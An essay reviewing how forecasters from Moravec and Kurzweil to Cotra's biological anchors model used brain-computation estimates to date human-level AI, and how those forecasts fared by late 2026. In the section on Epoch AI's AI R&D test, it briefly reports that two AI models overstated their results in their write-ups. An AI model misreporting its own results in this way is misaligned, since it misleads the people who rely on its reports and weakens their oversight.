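Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the human brain, and he used the falling price of computers to predict when that would happen. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. By the late 1990s, the amount seemed to be doubling every year. At that rate, machines costing about $1,000 would reach the required speed in the 2020s. Moravec expected supercomputers to be fast enough by about 2008, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do.

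Both hardware dates were good, if we count each instruction as one FLOP. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at standard precision, so $1,000 buys about half of Moravec's target.

Ray Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. In 1999, he predicted that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the brain's power. In his 2005 book, he lowered the target to 10¹⁶ but kept roughly the same date. Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs only about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, even by the company's most generous measure, which counts very low-precision arithmetic. Per $1,000, that is about a twelfth of the 1999 target, or about one four-hundredth at standard precision.

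Both men expected machines to match people some time after the hardware was ready. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2050. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by 2029. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared computers with the brain's processing power, and argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

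None of these deadlines has passed, though Kurzweil's looks reasonable. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had volunteers chat for five minutes with both a person and a language model, GPT-4.5. When the researchers told the model to adopt a persona, the volunteers took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews.

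Moravec also foresaw that developers would train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to many smaller ones. But he imagined a training computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot. If each robot's computer ran 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the training computer would run 10¹⁷. At that rate, it would need about 160 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI.

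### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she defined as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) describes her draft report.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. She treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then considered six ways of estimating what it had cost to produce one, or what it would cost to train a network like one. She called these estimates biological anchors:

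| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The examples last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
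| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

The three neural-network anchors get most of the weight, and they depend on the brain's computing power in two ways. A network that does as much computing per second as a brain takes a lot of computing to run, and its many parameters mean it also needs many training examples. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This is clear almost at once when a network is learning to predict the next word, but it might take months when one is learning to manage a company.

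The cost is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds per example

For example, suppose a network has 300 trillion parameters and uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, meaning as much material as a person takes in during a second, such as three or four words of text. If training requires one 30-second example per parameter, it would take 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 30, or about 10³² FLOP, which matches Cotra's median for short horizons.

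The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing power, but it assumes far fewer parameters and that each example lasts for years, because evolution gets feedback on a set of genes only over a lifetime. For the evolution anchor, which does not use the human brain, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

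The second half of the model estimates when a developer could afford the training. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, and that better methods would halve the required computing every two to three years. She capped spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and a 78 percent chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

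### A human lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to check. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match a brain, and a person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers passed that total several years ago:

| Model | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
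| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 500 |

Companies do not publish these totals for the leading models of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, roughly their recent rate, they would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, or 3,000 lifetimes.

Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed does not change the result much. Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training exceeded the top of that range. Yet PaLM, trained with 2.5 lifetimes of computing by the central estimate, solved only 57 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training a network with as much computing as a person's brain does by the age of 32 does not guarantee that the network will have that person's abilities.

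Cotra expected this and did not use the plain product of 10²⁴. According to Epoch AI, her calculation for this anchor gave about 10²⁷ FLOP, and she raised the median to 10²⁸. One reason was that human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that a low figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, already had enough computing to be transformative.

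Training runs have probably passed the adjusted lifetime anchor too. The anchor assumes 2020 methods, which have since improved. If those improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the anchor, but only about 1/800 of the median for short horizons.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could help build systems that automate other sciences. She also thought such an AI could learn from shorter examples than she had assumed. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. This moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

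The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. The models assumed that effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computing by about 600 and the second by about 140,000, which is about 230 times as much.

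Most of that difference came from better methods. The models assumed that efficiency would rise by 30 percent a year, but it tripled each year. Over five years, this error accounts for a factor of about 65, while faster growth in the amount of computing accounts for about 3.5. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do. Progress was in fact faster than even the study's rate, which is equivalent to an improvement of about 70 percent a year.

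In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even 14 months is much shorter than the two to three years Cotra assumed.

A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an online discussion, argues instead that the original dates were too late mainly because the model left out AI's future help with AI research. Adding that help moved the median by ten years, but most of its effect lies in the future, so it cannot explain why growth was already so far ahead of the forecast by 2025.

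Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, because she gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, and events with a 10 percent chance do happen. But Alexander points out that a forecast should not give such a low probability to what has since become a common expectation. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

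### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI risk, argued in 2021 that no such model could date the arrival of human-level AI. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing, but they have no comparable graph for the other two. The brain is only one data point, and it came from evolution, which works very differently from human engineering.

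Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy differently. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems sensible only because we know less about it.

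He also expected estimates based on today's methods to usually be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. And he was suspicious of the date itself, because the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued that the model gives a rough upper limit on the date and was never meant to pinpoint it. If developers can afford to train a transformative system by one expensive route in 2050, someone will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. Cotra had made the same point in her report, although she still treated the median as a central estimate after allowing for delays such as a shortage of data.

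Karnofsky did not think the energy comparison was fair either. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and began to match insects at about the power an insect uses. AI's progress had followed that pattern with computing power but not with energy. He also defended Moravec's 1988 book, which some read as predicting human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, though others dispute this. Even on that reading, Karnofsky thought the forecast was impressively close for one made decades ahead.

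Karnofsky has the better argument about whether computing is informative. Yudkowsky suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4, even if developers scaled it to the size of a brain. Networks descended from that design have since gone far beyond that level, although developers have also added new kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering. Astral Codex Ten concludes that none of these changes was the break with existing methods that Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

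Yudkowsky was closer on the date, however. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, while Yudkowsky had argued that human-level AI would come sooner than Cotra's model implied, either because existing methods would work faster than expected or because researchers would find new ones. The first of these now seems more likely. His view that knowledge matters as much as hardware also fits the later data, because the model's main error was to underestimate how fast methods would improve.

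### The Riemann hypothesis and a missing training method

Forecasts that give a single date for AI matching the brain are hard to judge against AI at the end of 2026, which is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

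Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so in this field the AI did more than match a typical human brain. The proof also fits the order of Moravec's landscape, in which theorem proving lay well below movement and social skill. But he thought the water had already reached the foothills, where theorem proving lay, in 1998. Two years earlier, a program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. AI took three more decades to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, so difficulty varied widely even within theorem proving.

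On October 7, 2026, about six weeks before Alpöge released the proof, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the human method, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

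One task cannot establish what AI can do in research generally, and Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they have not released. But the result matters for these forecasts because both Cotra and Davidson came to expect that AI would speed up its own development. A computer can immediately check whether each step of a mathematical proof is valid. Someone looking for a better training method has to choose which expensive experiments to run and decide whether a small improvement is real. The brain's computing power gives no reason to expect AI to master mathematical proofs before it masters research on training methods.

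### The brain or the trend?

A forecast of this type needs a target, which is based on the brain, and a growth rate. The predicted date depends much more on the growth rate than on small changes in the target. Kurzweil's target in 1999 was 200 times as high as Moravec's, yet he expected $1,000 computers to reach it at least as early because he assumed faster growth.

The same is true of Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and her target as about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Growing 3.6-fold a year, effective computing would close that gap in about 22 years. Growing 10.7-fold, it would take about 12. For comparison, the table shows how far different changes in the target would move the date. In the neural-network anchors, a brain with twice the computing power needs a network with twice the parameters and about twice the data, so the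 cost of training rises fourfold:

| Change in the target | Change in training cost | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the brain computing power, as between two healthy people | 4 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| Ten times the brain computing power | 100 times | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| Long horizon instead of short | 100,000 times | 9 years | 5 years |
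| Top of Carlsmith's range instead of the bottom | 100 million times | 14 years | 8 years |

The twofold range in neurons among healthy people therefore makes very little difference. The full uncertainty about the brain matters more, but a forecaster who chose a target near the middle of the range would have lost more accuracy from a wrong growth rate than from a wrong target. Cotra's anchors ran from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so comparisons with the brain had not narrowed the target much. Alexander found that the most plausible anchor lies near the average of them all, but he could not tell whether this was good judgement or luck.

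The brain estimate was more useful as a rough guide. In 1998 or 2020, someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away could learn from it that computers would have processing power comparable to the brain's within decades. The commenter who defended Cotra's model in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* considered this approach a bad way of forecasting AI, but better than all the others.

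Some forecasters have since set targets without reference to the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long each task takes a human expert. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses these measurements to estimate the effective computing needed to automate programming. It still uses the trend in computing, but bases its target on the performance of existing AI instead of the brain.

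Forecasts of this kind have also changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published its model. That milestone is easier to reach than transformative AI, so his date is not directly comparable with Cotra's. Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on January 14. By February she thought her software engineering predictions were "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).
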